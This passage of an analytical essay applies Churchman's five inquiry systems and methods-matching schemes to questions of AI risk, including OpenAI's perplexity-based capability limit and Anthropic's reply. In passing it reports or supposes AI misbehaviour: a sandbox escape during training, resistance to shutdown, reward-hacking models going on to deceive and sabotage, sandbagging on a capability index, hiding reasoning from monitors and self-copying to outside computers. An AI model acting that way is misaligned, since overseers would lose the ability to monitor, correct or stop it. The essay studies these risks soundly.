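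A manager can still choose the wrong method. Courtney and colleagues warn that Singerian inquiry can lead a community away from reality and towards "its own form of illusion" unless somebody monitors it carefully. They also think that organisations short of time often have no reasonable guarantor except consensus among their own members. If so, the system meant to direct the others may in practice depend on that consensus. Pragmatists should accept a test of whether people who choose their methods this way reach better decisions.

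### Sorting problems before solving them

Under the matching rule, the type of problem determines the method. But identifying the type is itself an inquiry, which needs a method. If the rule also governs the choice of that method, the inquirer must first identify what type of problem classifying her original problem is, and so on without end.

The difficulty is practical as well as logical. Peachey and Hall (2005), in *Knowledge Management and Churchman's Inquirers*, a paper that supports the rule, observe that many problems look structured until the analyst gets deep enough to notice missing information. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* concludes that a consultant needs a separate method for defining the problem. Using systems thinking to define the problem might seem to make matters worse, since some critics complain that a systems thinker must know everything in order to know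 anything. *A System of Systems Methodologies* gives the usual answer, that understanding the whole system is an ideal nobody has to reach before acting.

In practice, people stop the regress by guessing and then correcting the guess. A nurse in an emergency department decides who needs a doctor first without knowing what is wrong with anybody. How well this works depends on whether people notice their wrong guesses. Suppose that a calculation costs £2,000 and a full debate costs £30,000, and that one in ten problems that look well-defined are not. An organisation that starts with the calculation and holds a debate only when the calculation turns out to be inadequate will spend on average

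$$2{,}000+0.1\times 30{,}000=£5{,}000,$$

a sixth of the cost of debating everything. If it overlooks half of the misjudged problems, and each of those leads to a mistake costing £1 million, the average becomes

$$2{,}000+0.05\times 30{,}000+0.05\times 1{,}000{,}000=£53{,}500.$$

Debating everything would then be less wasteful, if the debates caught the mistakes. The regress is therefore a smaller threat than a misjudged problem that nobody notices, and people are most likely to miss the misjudgment when they all agree.

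Whoever classifies a problem gains power over the answer. If a council calls the site of a waste incinerator a technical question, it will hire engineers and the residents will have no vote. According to Dwivedi and Midgley in *Festschrift for Mike Jackson*, the British systems theorist Michael Jackson tried to address this in 1988. He wanted analysts to question their instructions with the people involved, and to consider who holds power, before choosing a method. In the incinerator case, residents would at least know about the classification before it was made.

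### Five standards of truth

If each system has its own reason for accepting an answer, and no reason overrides the others, then nothing can settle a dispute between two systems. An inquirer could defend almost any claim by choosing a system that supports it. For example, parents who distrust vaccines could agree among themselves, call themselves qualified and claim expert consensus.

Mitroff rejects this conclusion. He has written that people who speak of "alternate facts" are partly right, because different theories lead people to different facts, as when the economist and the criminologist collected different data about the same empty buses. But he considers them profoundly wrong to give all these facts equal standing, because the theories behind them do not have equal weight.

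This is sensible, but it requires a standard for comparing the theories. If the standard is breadth, Mitroff is relying on systems thinking again, and the argument is circular again. A better reply is that a guarantor, in Mitroff and Turoff's modest sense, does not make an answer true. Two systems can therefore disagree about what justifies a claim while both accept that events could refute it. For example, the parents agreed that vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella caused autism, but their claim could still be tested. If it were true, vaccinated children should have more autism than unvaccinated children, and a Danish study of more than 650,000 children found in 2019 that they did not.

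This reply applies to any claim with observable consequences. It helps much less with questions that are hard to test, since two inquirers may have to act on conflicting answers before any result arrives. It also does not help with disagreements about values, such as whether a safer street is worth the lost parking spaces. In those cases the classification can show why people disagree, but it contains no standard that both sides must accept.

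### Evidence for the matching rule

Peachey and Hall match each system to a type of problem. They assign delivery routes to analytic modelling, coordinating a course with several sections to expert consensus, new products to multiple perspectives, union negotiations to dialectical debate, and corporate ethics to systems thinking. They also say that systems thinking can handle any of the other types, which makes the rule hard to refute where it concerns systems thinking.

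Peachey and Hall draw their support from published studies that they chose as examples of ideal situations for the systems. One describes how the telecommunications company Nortel Networks developed new products. They consider this a natural case for multiple perspectives because some of the factors were well defined and others were not. The example illustrates the rule, but it cannot show how well Nortel would have done with a different method.

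The rule predicts that the method that does better on one type of problem will do worse on the other, so a proper test needs at least two methods and two types of problem. If teams using debate outscored teams using a formal model by two points on both wicked and well-defined problems, debate would be the better method regardless of the type of problem. The experiments on structured disagreement mostly compared methods on problems that somebody could mark, so they covered only part of this design.

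Even a correct rule might have little effect on what people do. In *Ways of Seeing Wholes*, a doctoral thesis on managers and systems methods, Charlton (2022) argues that managers won't necessarily use a systems method even when it suits the problem. They become reluctant to look at the bigger picture if they expect that doing so will tie them to detailed plans for an unknowable future.

### The Inquiry Mode Questionnaire

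Allen Harrison and Robert Bramson turned the five systems into a personality test in 1977. Their Inquiry Mode Questionnaire, or InQ, has 18 questions, each with five endings that the respondent ranks from 5 (most like me) to 1 (least like me). Each ending represents a style of thinking that corresponds to one of the systems: Synthesist (Hegel), Idealist (Kant), Pragmatist (Singer), Analyst (Leibniz) or Realist (Locke). In *Systems ReThinking*, Kienholz recommends the test to organisations that want their staff to understand how they make decisions, and reports that 37 per cent of North Americans prefer the Idealist style and only 11 per cent the Synthesist.

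If the InQ measured five distinct styles, that would be some evidence that the systems correspond to real differences between people. Jones (2006) reproduces the test's main technical results in *Thinking Style Differences of Female College and University Presidents*. When 63 students took the test twice, six weeks apart, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.52 for the Idealist style to 0.75 for the Synthesist. Jones gives the median as 0.75, but the median of the five figures is 0.65. The scores are therefore only moderately stable, and a person's top style could easily change between sittings.

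The developers also used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together. Ideally, all 18 endings written for a style would fall into the same group. The Synthesist (Hegel) came closest, with 13. Only 5 of the Pragmatist (Singer) endings were linked most strongly to the Pragmatist group, while 8 were linked most strongly to the Idealist (Kant) group. Across the whole test, 41 of the 90 endings were linked most strongly to their own style's group, compared with the 18 expected by chance. These results suggest that the test separates Hegel from the others much better than it separates Singer from Kant.

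The scoring creates a further problem. Every respondent hands out the same 270 points, so a high score for one style forces the others down. If $k$ scores always have the same total and vary equally, with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their sum is zero:

$$k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\bar{r}\sigma^2=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar{r}=-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

With five styles, the average correlation $\bar r$ must be −0.25, and the two sets of correlations that Jones reproduces average −0.26 and −0.25. This arithmetic makes the styles look opposed on average, regardless of how people think. For the same reason, someone who uses all five systems brilliantly and someone who uses none of them well can both score 54 on every style, so the test cannot identify the versatile inquirer whom Singer's followers most admire.

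Jones gave the InQ to women who led American colleges and analysed 328 replies. More than three-quarters scored highest as Idealists or Analysts, and the Synthesist was the least preferred style. The test records what people say they prefer, and Jones did not set out to measure whether the few Synthesists ran their colleges better. The results therefore don't show whether having so few Synthesists is a problem, though the matching rule might suggest it is, since college presidents surely face many wicked problems.

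Other research on thinking styles has had similar problems. *Unkept promises of cognitive styles* describes the field's original promise that a less intelligent person could still do well in a situation that matched their style. It notes that researchers have studied such styles since the 1950s without settling on a widely accepted model.

### Jackson and Keys's grid

Jackson and Paul Keys published a rival matching scheme in 1984. Specialists in systems methods were then divided between a "hard" camp, which built models to find the best solution, and a "soft" camp, which explored how different people saw a situation. Jackson and Keys argued that each approach suited different circumstances, and sorted problems by how complex the system is and whether the people involved agree on its purpose. The table shows where some well-known methods fit in the version that Jackson and Robert Flood popularised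 in 1991.

| | Simpler system | More complex system |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree on the purpose** | Operations research | Stafford Beer's model of what an organisation needs to survive |
| **People disagree** | Mason and Mitroff's rating of assumptions | Ackoff's interactive planning |

The grid has an advantage over Mitroff and Turoff's rule because it separates complexity from disagreement. People can all want the same thing from a very complex system, such as a national electricity network, and two neighbours can quarrel bitterly over a simple fence.

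The two schemes also give conflicting advice. Mitroff and Turoff reserve debate for the most wickedly ill-structured problems, whereas Flood and Jackson assign its best-known procedure to simpler systems, arguing that exposing assumptions deals with disagreement but not with complexity. Both positions are plausible, so careful reasoning about which method suits which problem can lead to different answers, and the matching rule needs evidence as well.

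Dwivedi and Midgley report that Jackson expanded the grid from four boxes to six in 1987 and to nine in 2019, and that it attracted many critics, including Midgley. Jackson himself writes in *Beyond a System of Systems Methodologies* that the work needs "surer theoretical foundations" if it is to make progress. The Systems Thinking Alliance's *What is System of Systems Methodology (SOSM)?* describes the grid as a way to expose what each method assumes about a problem and to help choose a method. The first use is easier to defend, because an analyst can learn that operations research assumes an agreed purpose without knowing whether the grid as a whole picks the best method.

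### A theory or a checklist

The overlaps, the missing guarantors and the circular ranking are serious flaws in a theory of knowledge, which should identify the kinds of justification and which of them to trust when they conflict. The five systems do not reliably do either. The lack of a common standard makes these problems worse when events cannot settle the dispute.

The five systems can still be used as a checklist despite these objections. Items on a checklist may overlap, and users can add one about track records or controlled trials if they notice it is missing. Someone who asks all five questions about a claim does not have to classify the problem first, so she avoids both the regress and the untested matching rule. Asking what data support a forecast, what model it follows from and who would dispute it might take an afternoon, whereas a full inquiry under each system could take a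 year.

Sensible checklists do not always work, however. In 2009, a study of eight hospitals around the world reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after staff began using a 19-item safety checklist. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall. Researchers could test the five questions by planting faults in a set of business plans and counting how many planners find with and without the list.

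## Choosing methods for questions about AI risk

Anyone who puts the five questions to a claim about AI risk still has to decide which of them deserve the most time. This varies by claim, because "AI risk" covers many issues that have little in common. For example, a company can find out in an afternoon how many of 200 test questions its model gets right, but it can't use testing to determine how much risk of catastrophe people should accept.

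| Question | Type | System to start with | Likely failure | Nearest available check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does this model score on this test? | Well-defined | Analytic modelling | Faulty questions, or questions the model saw in training | New questions, marked by an outsider |
| Does this model help novices to make a biological weapon? | Well-defined, but too dangerous to test directly | Expert consensus, based on trials | The practice task leaves out the hardest steps | A harmless version of the task, with and without the model |
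| How much will AI improve in the next year? | Well-defined, with an answer soon | Expert consensus, with a record of each expert's accuracy | Forecasters share an error | Next year's results |
| How much will AI add to losses from ransomware? | Well-defined, with poor data | Analytic modelling | The model omits a new kind of attack | Ransom payments and insurance claims |
| Could staff stop a faulty AI agent in time? | A mess, but partly testable | Systems thinking | Analysts draw the boundary too tightly | Unannounced drills |
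| Would a much more capable system resist shutdown? | Hard to test | Multiple perspectives | Every view relies on experience with weaker systems | Experiments on today's systems |
| Will AI cause human extinction this century? | Hard to test | Dialectical debate | The better persuader wins, or nobody moves | Earlier events that the two sides predict differently |
| What level of risk is acceptable, and to whom? | Wicked | Systems thinking | The people who bear the risk have no say | Asking them, and looking at the risks they accept elsewhere |

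The third column is only a starting point, since nobody has properly tested the rule that the type of problem should decide the method. The column also departs from that rule in one row, where it lists debate for a question about human extinction. Mitroff and Turoff reserve debate for problems whose nature is in dispute, whereas everybody can agree on what "human extinction" means. Debate is still useful there because the two sides start from different assumptions and have little data that could settle which is right.

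The answer to even the easiest question in the table can mislead. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best language model scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Scores then stopped rising at about 93 per cent, because around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Every score was arithmetically correct, but the scores could no longer show which of two strong models was better.

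A more serious mistake is to answer one question in the table and report the result as an answer to another. A company does this when it uses its model's low score on a chemistry test to call the model safe, which is a claim about acceptable risk.

### When the outcome comes too late

People have to act on several of these questions before they can learn the answers. They can still check parts of their reasoning, for example by looking for earlier events related to the outcome.

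Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, give the example of asteroids large enough that one has a 0.004 chance of hitting Earth in any year. A century without a hit is quite likely, since $0.996^{100}\approx 0.67$, and anyone who counted only hits would then underestimate the danger. Near misses are much more informative. The circle inside the Moon's orbit has about 3,600 times the area of Earth's disc, so, ignoring gravity, about 15 asteroids of this size should pass through it each year. By counting them for ten years, astronomers could estimate the rate to within about 8 per cent.

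AI has near misses too. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it during training, and that OpenAI responded in September by halting both training and tests of its strongest models. Astronomers can use geometry to calculate how many near misses to expect for each hit. No comparable method exists for AI, so nobody knows whether ten such escapes or ten million would happen for each catastrophe.

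An indicator therefore helps only as much as people can agree on what it means. Suppose that an event is 80 per cent likely within five years if AI is on course for disaster, and 40 per cent likely if it is not. Seeing the event doubles the odds of disaster, which raises a 10 per cent estimate to about 18 per cent. Most of the "cruxes" in the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters changed people's estimates by less than that. Beard and colleagues also note that superforecasters lose much of their advantage on questions more than a year ahead, so a good record on near-term indicators may be weak evidence of good judgement about events decades away.

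Another check is to change the assumptions and see how far the answer moves. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute about laboratory research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. Two teams estimated the chance that this research would start a global pandemic by multiplying the probability that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the probability that it then gets out. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Comparing the estimates is useful because both teams can then see which records of laboratory accidents to look for, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Varying the two probabilities would also never reveal a route to a pandemic that the model left out.

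The strongest substitute for a test is agreement between methods that fail in different ways. Suppose a method indicates danger 80 per cent of the time when there is danger and 20 per cent of the time when there is none. Someone who starts at even odds should raise the probability of danger to 80 per cent after one such result. If a second, independent method with the same accuracy also indicates danger, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the second method always makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent.

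Independent methods are rare in this field. All the sources on AI that Beard and colleagues found depended at least partly on somebody's opinion. A survey of AI researchers and a formal model that takes its probabilities from AI researchers are not independent, because both will be wrong if the researchers are. It is better to combine a survey with experiments on current systems and records of real incidents, because these don't change with researchers' opinions.

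### Ten ways to estimate a catastrophe

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantify the risk of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a related catastrophe. They rated ten methods on four criteria: how well the method uses the little evidence there is (rigour), whether it measures uncertainty or hides it, how easily a small research group could use it (accessibility), and how much its results help people to set and explain policy (usefulness).

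| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
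| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averages of expert opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Averages weighted by skill | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning, such as Delphi | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

One philosophical argument is the "doomsday argument", which uses the position of people alive today in human history to estimate how long humanity will last. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. A Bayesian network does the same but lets one event change the probability of others, so it can represent a race between AI companies that weakens every safeguard at once.

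No method does well on everything. The best-rated option, adapting a large scientific model, has worked for pandemics, climate change and asteroids because scientists had already built such models for other purposes, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended structured questioning of experts instead of the loose surveys then in use, and recent forecasting tournaments and panels have largely followed that advice.

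They also found that combining survey answers can mislead. Suppose three experts each estimate the chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will exist, and the chance that it would then cause extinction.

| Expert | Superintelligence | Extinction if it exists | Extinction from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |
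| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25 per cent, nearly three times the median of the experts' own conclusions.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied the same year. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises the paper. Baum's first point is that nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe without studying how severe the event would be:

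$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{event})\times P(\text{severe enough}\mid\text{event}).$$

If nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would have a 20 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the risk that it ends civilisation is 2 per cent. Baum objects that most of the studies in the review estimated only the first probability. Anyone who estimates the chance of losing control of AI and calls it the risk of extinction makes the same omission, because the estimate leaves out the chance that losing control would lead to extinction.

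Baum also noticed that the methods with good results are hard to use, and the ratings support this. If very low counts as 1 and high as 4, with halves for the mixed ratings, the average of the other three scores has a correlation of about −0.86 with accessibility. The same people gave all the ratings, though, and may have marked quick methods down because they were quick. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off in their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, but thought that researchers could easily improve on both counts. For example, their original review had noted that a few hours of training teaches most people to judge how sure they are, but hardly anyone who published an estimate had taken it.

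The most useful part of Baum's reply is about when a risk is worth quantifying. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would halve the chance of a £10 billion disaster. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5 per cent and someone who puts it at 25 per cent should both buy the safeguard, so narrowing their disagreement would not change the decision.

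### What AI companies have taken up

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for methods in industries with more experience of danger, such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They chose ten techniques for finding risks, analysing them or deciding whether to act. They strongly recommended three: sorting risks into systematic lists, Delphi, and risk matrices, which are grids that rate each risk by likelihood and consequence.

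They acknowledged that all three methods have limits. A list of risks always misses some. For Delphi, they knew of only one study of long-range accuracy, in which a panel correctly predicted 14 of 18 developments in American mental health care over 30 years. That is better than guessing, but the panel had a long history of mental health care to learn from. In a risk matrix, the same danger can get a different rating when someone describes it in more detail. A 20 per cent risk of a disaster may be rated urgent, but if it is split into ten separate routes of 2 per cent each, none of them may be. Someone using a matrix must also decide how many deaths are as bad as, say, lasting damage to public debate, and no technique can decide that for them.

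None of the ten techniques sets two opposed views against each other. A company that adopted all ten would have ways to collect opinions and diagram causes, but no routine for questioning an assumption all its staff share.

OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before it released GPT-4. According to Koessler and Schuett, the forecasters predicted that a later launch would reduce the competitive pressure between companies. Since then, the practice that has spread most visibly is testing models for dangerous abilities, which Koessler and Schuett considered necessary but did not review. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have published frameworks that set out in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping a novice to build a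 biological weapon. The developers then test for those abilities. One test compares how often novices with and without the model succeed at a harmless simulation of the main steps.

This makes part of a hard question well-defined. But Open Philanthropy warns that tests of ability are not on track to play the role people expect, and a rule of the form "if the model can do this, we will do that" fails if the test misses the ability. Deciding what is "intolerable" is also a value judgement, and in these frameworks the developer makes it.

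### A limit measured in perplexity

A proposal from OpenAI raises nearly every type of question in the table. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

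As a yardstick, OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. If the fragments that actually came next had probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, then

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}.$$

Suppose a model gave three successive fragments probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its loss is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15, and lower is better for both. A perplexity of 2.15 means the model was about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

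Computing a model's loss on a text is a well-defined problem. Two engineers with the same model, text and rules will get the same number, and debate could not improve it. But the laboratories do not currently share a text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each measures loss on its own private code. On OpenAI's code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems.

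The way a model divides up text also affects its score. If two models predict the same document equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,250, their losses per fragment are 0.90 and 0.72. The difference of 0.18 comes entirely from how they divide the text, yet it equals most of OpenAI's progress since GPT-3.5.

Expert consensus is the right system for this, as it is for weights and measures. The laboratories could agree on one text and measure loss per character on it. An independent body would have to keep the text secret so that models could not learn it in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that OpenAI's sample is small. A second text would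 be worth having because a new sample would show who is right.

A formal model can then estimate when a limit will be reached. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the laboratories set a limit 0.06 below their current loss, they would have 2.7 years to prepare at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The calculation assumes that the new rate continues, and it rests on less than a year of data.

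### What the yardstick misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text, and does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Second, laboratories could shift the number by adjusting their training or the format of the test. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic researchers had reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and sabotage in other settings.

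oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out some of Kaplan's figures. The index in the last column combines the results of many tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a description of the underlying method, explains that it estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models which took different tests can share a scale.

| OpenAI model | Loss (approximate) | Anthropic's capability index |
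|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Even if every laboratory had measured its loss perfectly and obeyed the limit, they would have held back the wrong model. This is an error of the third kind, a precise answer to the wrong question, because loss measures how well a model predicts text and people wanted to know what it can do.

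The two companies can interpret the same figures differently, as in a dialectical debate. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A critic of the limit would say that nearly three years of progress could have happened without exceeding it. A defender would say that OpenAI returned to pretraining because reinforcement learning on an old base was yielding smaller gains, so a limit on the base would eventually slow everything. They disagree about how much reinforcement learning can improve a model whose pretraining stays fixed. A laboratory could test this by training one base model with steadily more reinforcement learning and checking whether the gains level off.

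The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan wants to work on shared measures. Both assume that laboratories should keep building more capable models as long as they can monitor them. A debate between the two companies will not expose that assumption. Someone who wants to stop altogether, or who sees no need for a limit, would have to take part.

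### What to limit, and for whom

Even a better measure of AI ability would not solve the harder problem of predicting when people would lose control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post's central argument, that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond people's control if it is vastly beyond their understanding. In this argument the danger comes from the gap between AI and people, but perplexity measures only the AI. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next fragment of a text. AI therefore overtook people at this task years ago with no loss of control, so the size of its lead on this measure cannot show where control would fail.

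"People" also needs a definition. A limit relative to the average adult would be far stricter than one relative to the best specialist in each field, or to a government department with its own AI systems. If the limit may rise as human abilities grow, whoever has the best tools strongly influences how high it goes. No measurement can settle which comparison is right, because each protects different people.

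The participants do not agree on what they are trying to prevent. Altman and Brockman fear losing control of AI. Kaplan wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that AI is moving too fast for institutions, and complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI means or how to do it. As with street crime, each account of the problem leads to a different remedy, which needs its own measure of success.

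The multiple perspectives system is suited to collecting several measures, each with its own data. Some governments have relied on the computing power used in training, and California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer operations than that in a training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Kaplan proposes tracking AI's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would also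 track how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

These measures are more useful together because they fail in different ways. If a laboratory moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its loss would stay steady but its score on the capability index would rise. A model that deliberately did badly on the index might still appear in the company's records of which people or AI systems do its research. The laboratories would have to decide beforehand what to do when the measures conflict, or each could follow whichever one allowed its next release.

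Widening the inquiry further brings in people who have no say in these decisions. Constantin reports OpenAI's view that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Yet the proposal so far is for laboratories to agree on a limit among themselves. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the limit is safe, because they share many assumptions and a commercial interest in continuing. Their expertise doesn't help much with placing the limit either. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in OpenAI's essays, whereas Kaplan's post discusses evaluators who would work inside the laboratories. Such evaluators would improve measurement, but somebody would still have to decide what they should protect and for whom.

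### An order of work

Suppose that laboratories and governments had six months to set a first limit. They could start with a day or two of systems thinking, to write down what harm the limit should prevent, who would bear that harm and what decision depends on the number. Doing this first is the best protection against spending the remaining months on the wrong problem. They would need to include workers, users and people from countries without large AI companies, since experts alone are unlikely to notice whom they have left out.

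Next, they should calculate or test whatever they can by measuring every model on the same secret text, running the capability tests, and trying to get models past the monitoring. This will settle some disputes.

For what remains, they should ask for separate judgements before anyone meets. Experts in security, machine learning and the running of dangerous industries could each privately estimate how likely a model at a given level is to evade its monitors. Another group should build a risk model, using inputs from incidents and experiments wherever possible so that it does not repeat the experts' guesses. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who had also compared such methods, suggested giving the results of every method to one panel for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this would make different methods more alike. That is less of a problem if each group writes down its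 answer before seeing anyone else's.

Debate should come after that, because it is slow and favours good talkers. The organisers can confine it to assumptions that would change the limit, and should include at least one that everyone accepts. If no participant sincerely rejects it, they should look for an outsider who does. Both sides should submit their factual claims early enough for others to check them.

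The group will probably still disagree at the end of six months, but it has to choose a limit anyway. It can choose one that works tolerably well under every view it hasn't ruled out, as analysts do under deep uncertainty, and write down what would change its mind. For example, it might agree to lower the limit if any laboratory finds a model that hides its reasoning from monitors, and to review the limit after a year in any case. Writing this down gives later critics something to check, even if the outcome everybody fears never happens.

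### When one method is enough

Most questions do not need several methods. A test is enough if it can settle the question before the decision has to be made. A company that wants to know whether a filter blocks recipes for nerve gas can try a few thousand requests, and a panel discussion would only delay the answer. One method is also enough when no plausible answer from another would change the decision, as with the £10 million safeguard.

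Sometimes there is no time to use a second method. If engineers see an AI agent copying itself to outside computers, they should cut the connection first and ask afterwards whether the agent was dangerous. Cutting the connection unnecessarily would waste a few hours of work, while leaving a dangerous agent connected could do much more harm.

A less obvious reason to use only one method is that each extra method gives people another chance to get the answer they want. If each of three independent methods has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of them passes it is $1-0.9^3$, or about 27 per cent. Requiring all three to pass it would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, but a company under pressure to release may run three assessments and publish only the favourable one. An outsider who suspects this should prefer a single method, with the company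 naming in advance both the method and the result that would stop the release.
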